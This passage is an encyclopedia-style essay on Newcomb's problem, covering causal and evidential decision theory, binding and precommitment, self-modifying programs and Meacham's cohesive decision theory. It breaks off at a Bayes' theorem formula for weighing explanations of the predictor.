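# Commitment and simulation in Newcomb's problem: can a choice be treated as binding?

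## Newcomb's problem and what it means to commit

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices puts a large sum of money in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a small sum beside the box. Once the contents of the box are fixed, you decide whether to take the small sum as well as the box. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, because two plausible rules for choosing lead to opposite answers. Much of the debate concerns commitment. Almost everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself before the forecast to leaving the small sum, you should. Philosophers disagree about what you should choose after the forecast if you haven't bound yourself, and whether you may reason as if you had.

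### The boxes and the order of events

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he called the most consequential party he had attended, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).

One box holds $1,000, and a second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever you take. A predictor, which some writers make a demon or name Omega, forecasts your choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box. It leaves the box empty if it expects you to take both or to choose at random, such as by tossing a coin. In the usual telling, which Schmidtz and Wright follow in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the $1,000 box is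 transparent, so you can see the money.

The predictor examines you, forecasts your choice, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. You think the matter over and choose only after that. You know the rule and the predictor's record, but not what it forecast for you.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
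| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. One option dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, and it seems foolish to choose a dominated option.

The argument for taking one box is that it has a far higher expected value. If you take both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and you will get $1,000. If you take only one, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that too and you will get $1,000,000.

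Gardner's March 1974 column in *Scientific American*, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, included Nozick's comments on readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Many of the letter-writers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that two-boxers fully expect to get $1,000 but still think that taking both boxes is right.

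### Two theories of expected value

The dominance argument depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Nozick drew a second table whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if it is right and $0 if it is wrong. Neither option dominates in this table, so the dominance argument needs a reason why its own columns are the legitimate ones.

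Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who argues that she should not study because the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to ignore that passing depends on studying. The columns of a decision table have to be independent of the acts. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes this to mean probabilistic independence, so learning which act you perform should not change the probability of a column. Causal decision theory (CDT) requires only that the act have no causal influence on the column. In Newcomb's problem, "the predictor is right" is independent of the act in EDT's sense, and "the million is in the box" is independent in CDT's sense.

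EDT can also be written so that it works with any table, by letting the probabilities vary with the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world, u is the value of the outcome, and P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act. The philosopher Brad Armendt takes the formula from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory. The formula measures how much you would welcome the news that you had done A.

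CDT has several formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives David Lewis's version of 1981 as:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do, and its probability does not vary with the act. Robert Stalnaker proposed an older version in a letter to Lewis in 1972, which uses the probability that a state would obtain if you performed the act. Both versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

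Let p be your degree of belief that the million is in the box. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so you don't need to know p to choose.

For EDT, let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Then:

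V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. At R = 0.99, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. The expected values are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, or R = 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough for the theories to conflict.

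People may need higher accuracy than that before one-boxing seems right to them. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, although EDT then values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. The statistician Neal (2026), who defends CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one box. Neal also shows that the threshold depends little on the size of the prize. If the prize is only ten times the visible sum, R need only exceed 0.55. Making the predictor infallible doesn't settle the dispute either. Some hold that you are then choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, following Howard Sobel, that someone who one-boxes would still have done better by taking both.

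### Evidence and influence

Nozick distrusted the evidential calculation because of a case about parentage. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. T did not carry the gene, which also brings a tendency towards scholarly life. The man would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, whoever his father was. Choosing baseball would be evidence that T was his father, but Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose it for that reason, since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. On this view, the evidence an act gives about a state is no reason to choose the act unless it also influences that state.

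Schwarz's textbook adds an argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will tell you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. Since you know what she would advise without asking her, there seems to be no reason not to follow her advice.

One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up with more money. David Lewis replies in *Why Aincha Rich* that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. Schwarz draws a comparison with people who fly business class. They are richer on average than people in economy, but buying the more expensive ticket won't make you rich. I find no flaw in the comparison as far as it goes, but it assumes that the choice is related to the million in the same way that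 the ticket is related to the passenger's wealth, which one-boxers deny.

Nozick warned against relying too heavily on parallels between cases. Whatever makes one case obvious and another difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers a parallel should explain why the difficult case feels difficult.

### When a case is a real Newcomb problem

Small changes to the story make the conflict between the theories disappear. Neal lists thirteen conditions, and the most important ones are about timing. The predictor must make its forecast and fill the boxes before you start deliberating, and nobody may change the contents afterwards. You must then have plenty of time to think and be free to reach a conclusion you did not hold before. The predictor must also be part of the physical world and unable to see the future directly. Nozick also set aside backward causation,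 though some of Gardner's readers thought that a predictor this good would be evidence for it.

Other readers said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If the forecast came before they had started to consider the problem, they would take both boxes. If it came after, they would do their best to settle on one box, though a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that these few gave the predictor too little credit.

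The predictor has to be accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers separately. Suppose that 95% of people take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It would be right 95% of the time, but one-boxing would not be evidence that the box contains a million.

A Newcomb problem also requires that you know nothing that reveals the prediction. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Because her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, the story is not a Newcomb problem, however accurate the oracle has been.

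### Three things called commitment

People often say that you should "commit" to one box, and they can mean very different things by it.

A physical commitment removes the other option. For example, a man who wants to spend nothing on his way home can leave his wallet and phone at the office so that he cannot buy anything. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent would be a device, installed before the prediction, that stops you from taking the box with the $1,000.

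A precommitment is a resolution or disposition that you form in advance and that leaves the other option open. Suppose a woman resolves on Sunday to run every morning at six. On Wednesday it is raining, and she can stay in her warm bed. If she runs, it is because her resolution has held.

Treating a choice as binding requires no preparation. You evaluate the choice you are making now as if it had been fixed before the prediction. Suppose that an aunt who knows you well puts a cheque in your birthday card only if she expects you to write and thank her for last year's jumper. She posts the card on Monday. On Tuesday you think about the jumper for the first time, and you decide to write because the card of a nephew who writes will contain a cheque. Your letter cannot change what is in the envelope, but you reason as though it could, or at least as though your decision already existed on Monday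 and your aunt could read it.

Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's readers, wrote that the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". If he was right, one-boxing is obvious, since a chooser who moves first determines what goes into the box. Nozick answered that Heppe needed to explain why the original problem seems so much harder than the version in which the human moves first. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has offered something like that explanation. As Neal reports his view, you had already made your decision before the prediction, even if you had never considered the question, because deliberating only brings out a view you held all along. Neal objects that people do reconsider, and sometimes reach a conclusion quite different from the one they started with.

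### Judging an act and judging a policy

The disagreement is partly about whether to evaluate acts or policies. You judge an act given the world as it is when you perform it. A policy is a rule for acting in situations of a certain kind, and you judge it by how well it would serve you if you adopted it before the situation arose. The policy with the highest expected value at that earlier point is the ex ante optimal policy.

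In Newcomb's problem, even someone who cares only about causes can judge one-boxing the better disposition and two-boxing the better act. Before the predictor examines you, your disposition can influence what it finds and so what it puts in the box. If the predictor reads dispositions with 90% accuracy, being a one-boxer is worth $900,000 and being a two-boxer $101,000. These are causal expectations, since the disposition affects what goes in the box. Once the contents are fixed, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way for causal decision theorists to accept both results: it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

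Many people find that position unstable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and decision theory, holds that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choices, and the two-boxer seems to envy the one-boxer's choice. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, questions whether an act is worth performing just because the disposition to perform it is worth having. A commenter there answered that "only dispositions are of interest", because to take both boxes you would need to be built in a way that the predictor would already have noticed. That reply explains why a two-boxer should expect an empty box, but not why leaving the $1,000 behind would help her, and a causal decision theorist will say that it wouldn't.

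In Schwarz's version of the story, you knew nothing of the demon on the night it scanned your brain, and you had fitted no device and made no resolution. You are now standing in front of two boxes, and your choice comes too late to affect their contents unless you are a copy that the demon is running to make its prediction. Do you have a physical commitment, a precommitment, a choice you may treat as binding, or none of these?

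## Binding yourself before the prediction is made

In Schwarz's story you have no physical commitment, because nothing stops you from taking the second box, and no precommitment, because you resolved on nothing before the scan. At most you have a choice that you may treat as binding. People who think you may do so usually begin with a different story, in which you hear about the game early enough to bind yourself before the prediction is made.

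### What a binding device is worth

Suppose someone offers to sell you a bracelet a week before the predictor examines you. It won't come off until the game is over, and it will stop your hand if you reach for the $1,000. The predictor takes the bracelet into account and is as accurate about people who wear one as about people who don't.

A causal decision theorist knows that without the bracelet she will take both boxes. With it she will take one. With R again the predictor's accuracy, the most she should pay is the difference between a one-boxer's expected winnings and a two-boxer's:

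(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

| Accuracy R | Value of the bracelet before the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | $999,000 |
| 0.9 | $799,000 |
| 0.75 | $499,000 |
| 0.5005 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$1,000 |

CDT counts this gain because the bracelet, like a disposition, can influence the contents of the box. If the predictor is fallible, the formula probably underestimates the bracelet's value, since a predictor can read a bracelet more easily than a mind. If the predictor never misjudges anyone who wears one, the bracelet guarantees the million, and at R = 0.75 it is worth $749,000.

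If the seller instead arrives an hour after the predictor has filled the boxes, the bracelet can no longer influence the contents, and it will cost its wearer $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. A causal decision theorist will pay nothing for it, and she would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of one. Her theory and tastes are the same as they were last week, when the bracelet could still have got her a million.

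An evidential decision theorist doesn't need the bracelet at either time, since he expects to take one box anyway. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) reaches the same verdicts for agents that make a series of choices, with a contract in place of the bracelet. The causal agent signs only if she can do so before the prediction. The paper also proves that, under CDT, choosing a whole plan for your future acts is equivalent to choosing one act at a time. A causal decision theorist who hears of the game after the prediction therefore gains nothing by considering plans that start now.

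Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, argues that someone who binds herself before the prediction is made turns her later self into an automaton, which carries out a plan at the boxes without deciding anything. On his view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing because she earlier made the rational decision to put on a bracelet that binds her to it, but no one can rationally decide to one-box.

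### Predictions that come too early

The commitment has to come before the predictor gathers its information, so anyone who appeals to what you would have wanted "in advance" has to specify how far in advance. In some versions of the problem, nobody can commit early enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a demon that predicts your choice from your DNA at birth. Any commitment you make after that is too late, so CDT favours two-boxing at every point in your life. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines a predictor who makes her forecast before the chooser is born. Even a causal decision theorist with unlimited power to bind herself will then take both boxes and get $1,000.

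A prediction can also come so late that there is no Newcomb problem left. Neal discusses a suggestion by Slezak that a predictor could use brain recordings, which can reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. By that time her thinking is nearly over, and it may have caused the signal that the predictor reads. Neal calls so short a gap ridiculous. If you deliberate before the predictor fills the boxes, your deliberation might influence what goes into them, and then even a causal decision theorist has a reason to settle on one box. (A copy that the predictor runs would also be deliberating early enough, though whether a copy can commit itself to anything is another matter.)

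### Programs that rewrite themselves

Few people can change their dispositions at will, but a computer program might be able to. Yudkowsky argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that a two-boxing program with access to its own source code would rewrite itself to one-box if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. Editing its code would be an easy way to precommit. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses that name for the program that a CDT agent would write as its successor.

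Suppose the program rewrites itself at seven in the evening. If a predictor reads the code at eight, the new code can influence its prediction, so the program will make its successor take one box against that predictor. If a predictor read the code at six, nothing that happens at seven can affect its prediction, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in the box. The program will therefore make its successor take both boxes against that predictor, even if the predictor can work out from the old code exactly how the rewriting will go. Such a predictor would have filled the box at six if the program had been going to turn itself into an unconditional one-boxer. CDT doesn't count this in favor of that rewriting, because the rewriting wouldn't have caused the box to be filled.

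Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and is deciding whether to release a virus and demand money. The agent can still modify itself before he decides. If the original code would modify itself to refuse the demand, the researcher could deduce this and would not release the virus. But he bases his prediction on the original code, which the agent's later behaviour can't influence. Under CDT, and under any procedure that a CDT agent would adopt in its place, paying the blackmailer is the best available act.

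In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. But CDT implies that you should stop using CDT for future dilemmas and keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They would praise a theory for revealing its own flaws, but would not accept it as the standard of rational choice. Under their own theory, FDT, you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it.

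*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) lists a familiar causalist reply, that transforming yourself can be worthwhile without this counting against CDT. If a billionaire paid people to become bad at arithmetic, a good arithmetician might sensibly take the money, but that wouldn't show that anything is wrong with arithmetic.

The objection from Son of CDT goes further, because even a program that can rewrite itself completely doesn't do as well as one that was always a one-boxer. It also seems odd for an agent to treat two equally accurate predictors differently because one made its prediction before the agent rewrote itself at seven o'clock and the other made it after. The causal decision theorist will reply that the agent can influence only the later prediction. She thinks two-boxing against the earlier predictor is correct, so she doesn't see a program that still does it as flawed. The objection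 will persuade only those who already think the program should take one box against a predictor it can't influence.

### Acting as if you had bound yourself

The bracelet's value doesn't in general imply that, if you never had the chance to buy one, you should now act as it would have made you act, though some people draw this conclusion. Similarly, perhaps you should have insured your house against flooding, but if you didn't, you shouldn't order a new kitchen after the flood as though you had.

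One-boxers can answer that an insurer checks whether you bought a policy, while the predictor checks only what you are going to do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly notes that an agent that acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act can do exactly as well without any opportunity to precommit. This holds for an agent that already had this disposition when the predictor examined it. But someone standing at the boxes, unsure what sort of agent she is, still needs a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

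The philosopher David Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. On this view, if the disposition to one-box serves you best, one-boxing is rational too, and you don't need a bracelet to make you do it. Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which a person adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it is her plan, even if another act would look better to someone coming to the situation fresh. The woman who resolved on Sunday to run every morning is resolute if she treats the question as closed on a wet Wednesday.

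Both views fit a principle that Schwarz considers in another post, that if you can rationally choose a plan, you can rationally implement it. He finds that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the chooser may toss a coin. A causal decision theorist can readily explain such failures, because a plan to one-box has already had its effect on the predictor by the time you carry it out.

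Meacham separates two things that people might mean by the ability to bind yourself. You might have an extra option, like the bracelet, that takes you straight to the outcome of following a plan. Or you might have extra willpower, so that you always do what you planned. Willpower makes no difference to an agent who always acts as CDT prescribes. If her plan agrees with CDT, she would have followed it anyway, and if it conflicts with CDT, she can't follow it and remain such an agent. So Gauthier and McClennen can't get their result by giving a causal decision theorist more willpower, and have to change the account of which acts are rational.

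McClennen's and Gauthier's views also don't clearly help a chooser whom the demon scanned without warning. McClennen's view requires a plan, and she made none. On Gauthier's view, she may act on a one-boxing disposition if she already has one, even one she never thought about. If she doesn't, it is too late to acquire one.

### Meacham's alternative

Meacham's paper is a reply to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had defended standard decision theory in cases where it leads people to disaster. In one of these cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that she has heard every offer within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Each time, she reasons that one more piece can't make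 the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one.

If Eve could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would eat most of the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the theory isn't at fault, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations. Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

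Meacham rejects the principle because giving someone a way to bind herself gives her a different decision problem. A defender of the theory who says "if they had access to self-binding they'd be alright" is saying only that they would be all right in some other situation. Meacham compares a case in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting for him there. The man's chance of survival would rise to 50% if he had a randomising device whose results Death couldn't predict. Such a device would be useful, as omniscience would be, but that doesn't excuse a theory that handles his actual predicament badly.

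The Binding Principle gets some of its appeal from a more modest claim. If no rule of choice could save agents who lack the power to bind themselves, it would be unfair to blame any particular rule for failing to. Meacham accepts this claim but thinks it gives the standard theories no cover, because he can construct a rule that does save such agents. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem that an agent might face, and its value is:

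CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w : s) · u₀(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, u₀ gives the agent's initial utilities, and c₀(w : s) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows strategy s. This is an ordinary conditional probability in the evidential version, while the causal version uses a causal supposition. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem, which is the act she would have bound herself to if she could have.

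This is a precise account of treating a choice as binding. The agent needs no willpower, foresight or prior plan. What she learns still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to different evidence. In the 2009 draft of *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham called the rule "committal" decision theory. The published name suits it better, because the rule applies even to people who never committed to anything. The draft also lacks the distinction between extra options and extra willpower.

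The rule depends heavily on what "initial" means. The draft lists several readings without choosing one. The published paper calls the agent's first actual beliefs an arbitrary starting point and prefers the degrees of belief the agent should have with no evidence at all. Under the evidential version, you one-box against the demon that scanned you without warning. Under the causal version, you do so only if following the strategy from the start would have influenced the scan. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, you still seem to two-box under the causal version, because starting from different beliefs doesn't give you any influence over her.

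Meacham admits that the rule has strange results of its own. For example, a woman with a drinking problem enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. People have also asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial beliefs when she now has better ones. He replies that if "better" means better according to the standard theory, the question assumes that theory. Otherwise, he says, cohesive decision theory should be judged by whether it gives the right answers in particular cases. However, people disagree about the right answer in Newcomb's problem.

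### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that people who make it end up richer. Yudkowsky quotes a reply by the philosopher James Joyce, in whose version the predictor is a psychologist. Rachel took the $1,000 and found no million in her account. Irene refused it and is rich. Rachel argues, much as Lewis did, that she never had a chance to get the million. She can admit that she wishes she had been Irene's type without endorsing Irene's choice, because she is only wishing for the options Irene had.

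Yudkowsky thinks this misdescribes what Irene had. If the predictor rewarded a gene, or one particular way of reasoning, Rachel could fairly complain of bad luck. But the predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they decide to do so, so Rachel is envying a choice she could have made. Joyce and Yudkowsky mean different things by what Rachel could have had. Joyce counts only what Rachel could get given the contents of her account, which limits her to $1,000, while Yudkowsky counts what she would have got if she had been going to choose differently. Both views are consistent, and Yudkowsky himself says that his argument isn't a knockdown criticism of CDT.

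The objection is easier to feel when the stakes are pain. In Elga's short play, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them either way, but slightly worse if they don't touch it. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it and does nothing otherwise. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet made, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while children and cats walk past unharmed.

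Elga then describes a counterpart case, in which Professor Evidentia wants to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good. A week ago, a machine gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would refrain today, and left her alone if it predicted a shock. Evidentia reasons that a shock today is excellent evidence of only one shock in total. Most people find her as irrational as Causey, yet the two decisions have the same structure. Elga concludes that at least one of these reactions must be mistaken, so a defender of either theory has to explain where the mistaken one comes from.

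Causal decision theorists can also point to cases in which they end up richer. Meacham reports one from Arntzenius about a series of ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Either way, you would rather have bet on the Red Sox, so an evidential decision theorist bets on them every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

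An evidential decision theorist with a binding device would bind himself to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke. Under the Binding Principle, his losses would then be no objection to EDT. The losses of a causal decision theorist whose choice was predicted before her birth would still count against CDT, because she could not have bound herself beforehand. Meacham rejects the principle, so he lets both objections stand. He thinks the fact that one-boxers are richer makes rules like his own more attractive than either theory, and doesn't favour EDT over CDT.

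### A demon who pays two-boxers

Spohn thinks we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, even if we never expect to meet a predictor. One-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem, and the disposition seems to do no harm elsewhere. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and your options are the same, but the predictor has tried to work out what you would do in the original problem. It has put a million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one.

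Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon predicts perfectly, taking both boxes gets $1,000 for people who would one-box in the original problem and $1,001,000 for people who would two-box in it. Someone who meets each demon once earns $1,001,000 in total if they are disposed to one-box in the original problem, and $1,002,000 if they are disposed to two-box. These expected totals are the same at any level of accuracy, provided both demons are equally accurate.

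Schwarz sees no reason to think that you are more likely to meet one demon than the other. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that people often judge your character and reward you if they expect you to be trustworthy, while hardly anyone rewards people for being disposed to take advantage. Schwarz answered that such cases look like Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or some similar payoff, and that real people also care about integrity and each other.

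The reader's reply is the right kind of reply, since whether a general disposition does well depends on which predictors exist. But that makes binding yourself in advance a bet on which predictors you will face. Newcomb's Revenge rules out the argument that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers do better in general. It doesn't show that someone already facing the original game should take both boxes, and it gives you no reason to refuse the bracelet if you know that the original game is next week.

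### Commitment as moving first

Heppe, the reader who thought that the human in effect moves first, was treating the problem as a game. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, turns his idea into a matter of degree. The being places its money, and then you choose without seeing what it did. You believe with probability p that the being can look at your choice before you collect and change the contents to match. If it can, taking one box gets you the million and taking both gets you $1,000. If it can't, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one. A chooser who cares only about expected money should therefore take one box if

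p × $1,000,000 ≥ $1,000

Believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the being moves last is enough. The reasoning is entirely causal and doesn't depend on the being's past accuracy. If the being knows your p, it can use that to predict your choice perfectly.

The threshold shifts if you don't value money in proportion to its amount. If your utility rises with the square root of the sum, and you think the opaque box is empty for now, you will take one box only if p is at least about 3.2%. If you think the box is full, the threshold is about 0.05%. For a chooser who likes risk, there can be a middle range of p in which the being cannot predict reliably without making threats it would have no reason to carry out.

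Weber reads p as a measure of the being's commitment. At p = 0, the being is irrevocably committed to what it put in the box, and you should take both boxes. At p = 1, your choice decides the contents, so you gain from the being's inability to commit. This explains why some people one-box without having an unusual theory of choice, since they may suspect a trick. It doesn't settle the problem as philosophers pose it, because they stipulate that nobody changes the contents afterwards. That makes p zero, and under Weber's own rule you should then take both boxes.

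Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem conflates two different games, whose players they call Fearful and Realist. Fearful thinks that the predictor controls how its forecast depends on the choice, written P(forecast | choice), and that he controls only P(choice). If the forecast nearly always matches his choice, he should take one box. Realist thinks that the predictor controls P(forecast), and that she can set her own probabilities of choosing independently of the forecast, so she should take both boxes.

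These assumptions conflict, so Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which game you are playing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and you are equally likely to take one box or two. Then you will take one box on 90% of the occasions when it forecast one-boxing, but on only 10% of the occasions when it forecast two-boxing. Your choice is not independent of the forecast, but Realist requires it to be. With any accuracy above one half, it can be independent only if you are certain to choose one way. Wolpert and Benford conclude that neither the predictor's exact accuracy nor the order of events matters. Their analysis would be the same if the predictor "forecast" your choice after you had made it.

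Neal objects that Realist's game isn't Newcomb's problem. If the forecast is independent of the choice, the predictor has no skill, and the problem is defined by that skill. A two-boxer also doesn't have to believe that the forecast is independent of her choice. She can agree that the two nearly always match, and expect to find the opaque box empty, while denying that her choice influences the forecast. The order of events matters to her because, if the predictor looked at her choice before filling the box, her choice would cause the contents, and she would take one box.

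## A predictor that has been right a hundred times: which explanation to believe

The order of events matters to a causal decision theorist, but someone who meets the predictor may have no way to check that order. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that selects a human being, sets down the two boxes and flies away. In the 100 cases people have observed, everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky doesn't say how Omega manages this. Some explanations would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to take only the opaque box, so she has to decide how likely each of them is.

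### The rival explanations

In *Formalizing Newcomb's*, the LessWrong user cousin_it (2009) sorted possible predictors by how they might work, and readers added to the list. Paul Crowley suggested mind control and a conjuring trick in which Omega puts the million in the box after you have decided. The philosopher Toby Ord added luck and a quantum method that destroys the world whenever you choose the wrong option.

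| Explanation | What the predictor does | Choice it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Time travel | Learns your choice from the future | One box, if your choice affects the past |
| Simulation | Runs a copy of you and sees what it chooses | One box, if you might be the copy |
| Brain scanner or judge of character | Works out your choice from what you are like | Both boxes under CDT, one under EDT |
| Conjuring | Settles the contents after you choose | One box |
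| Mind control | Guesses, then makes you act on the guess | Neither, since you have no choice to make |
| Luck | Guesses | Both boxes |
| Quantum selection | Fills the box at random and destroys the world if you don't match it | Depends on how often it fills the box |

Ord's quantum method assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Only branches where Omega was right survive, so every surviving observer remembers a perfect record. If Omega fills the box half the time, the world has a 50% chance of ending whichever choice you make, so you should take one box and get $1 million if the world survives. If Omega leaves the box empty 99% of the time, taking one box has a 99% chance of ending the world. You should then take both boxes, which gives you $1,000 if the world survives.

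Ord says that if Omega predicts by time travel, the right choice depends on how time travel works. If Omega watches you choose and then goes back to fill the same box you will open, your choice causes its contents, and you should take one box. But if each trip into the past starts a new history, Omega watched you choose in the old one, and your choice in the new one may come too late to affect what is in the box.

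The brain scanner caused the most argument in the thread. cousin_it thought it was impossible, because if Omega can build one, you could build another, use it to find out what Omega predicted, and do the opposite. A reader replied that this shows only that the scanner can't be perfect, and that one with an accuracy of 99.9999999% would work just as well. Another imagined an Omega that declines to play with anyone whose plans would lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky said he had assumed Omega used a scanner. He didn't think it would need extraordinary powers, because people are strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, and anyone with an understandable reason for a choice is fairly easy to predict.

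If Omega can decline to play, it could also have a perfect record without much skill. Yudkowsky's Omega selects its players and might select only people whose choice is obvious. One reader joked that Omega could be reading the answers people had posted in the thread.

### What the record can rule out

A predictor that tossed a fair coin before each game would be right 100 times in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Lucky guessing would be somewhat more likely to succeed if most players chose the same option. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many of the hundred took each option, but suppose 95 took one box and 5 took both. If Omega guessed at random, saying "one box" 95% of the time, its chance of being right about all hundred would be about 1 in 420 million, which is still far too small to take seriously.

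Good judgment of character explains the record much better. If Omega has a 99% chance of being right about each player, it will be right about all hundred with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 95% accuracy the probability falls to 0.006, and at 90% to 0.00003.

Conjuring, perfect simulation and time travel would each produce the record with certainty, so you can't use the record to tell which of them is correct, and another thousand successes wouldn't help. You would need different evidence, such as footage from a camera inside the opaque box, which would expose a conjuror. A simulator would have trouble with a player who let a radioactive atom decide for her, but a conjuror or a time traveller would not. Without such evidence, your relative confidence in the three explanations has to stay where it was before you saw any games.

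### Occam's razor as a prior

Occam's razor is the principle that you shouldn't suppose more kinds of thing than you need to. One way to apply it here is to give an explanation a lower prior probability for every new kind of thing it requires. Conjuring requires nothing new, since people already do it. Simulation requires a machine that can run a human mind. Time travel requires both a machine and a law of nature that allows the machine to work.

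Bayes' theorem combines these priors with the record:

P(E | record) = P(E) × P(record | E) / Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(record | Eᵢ)

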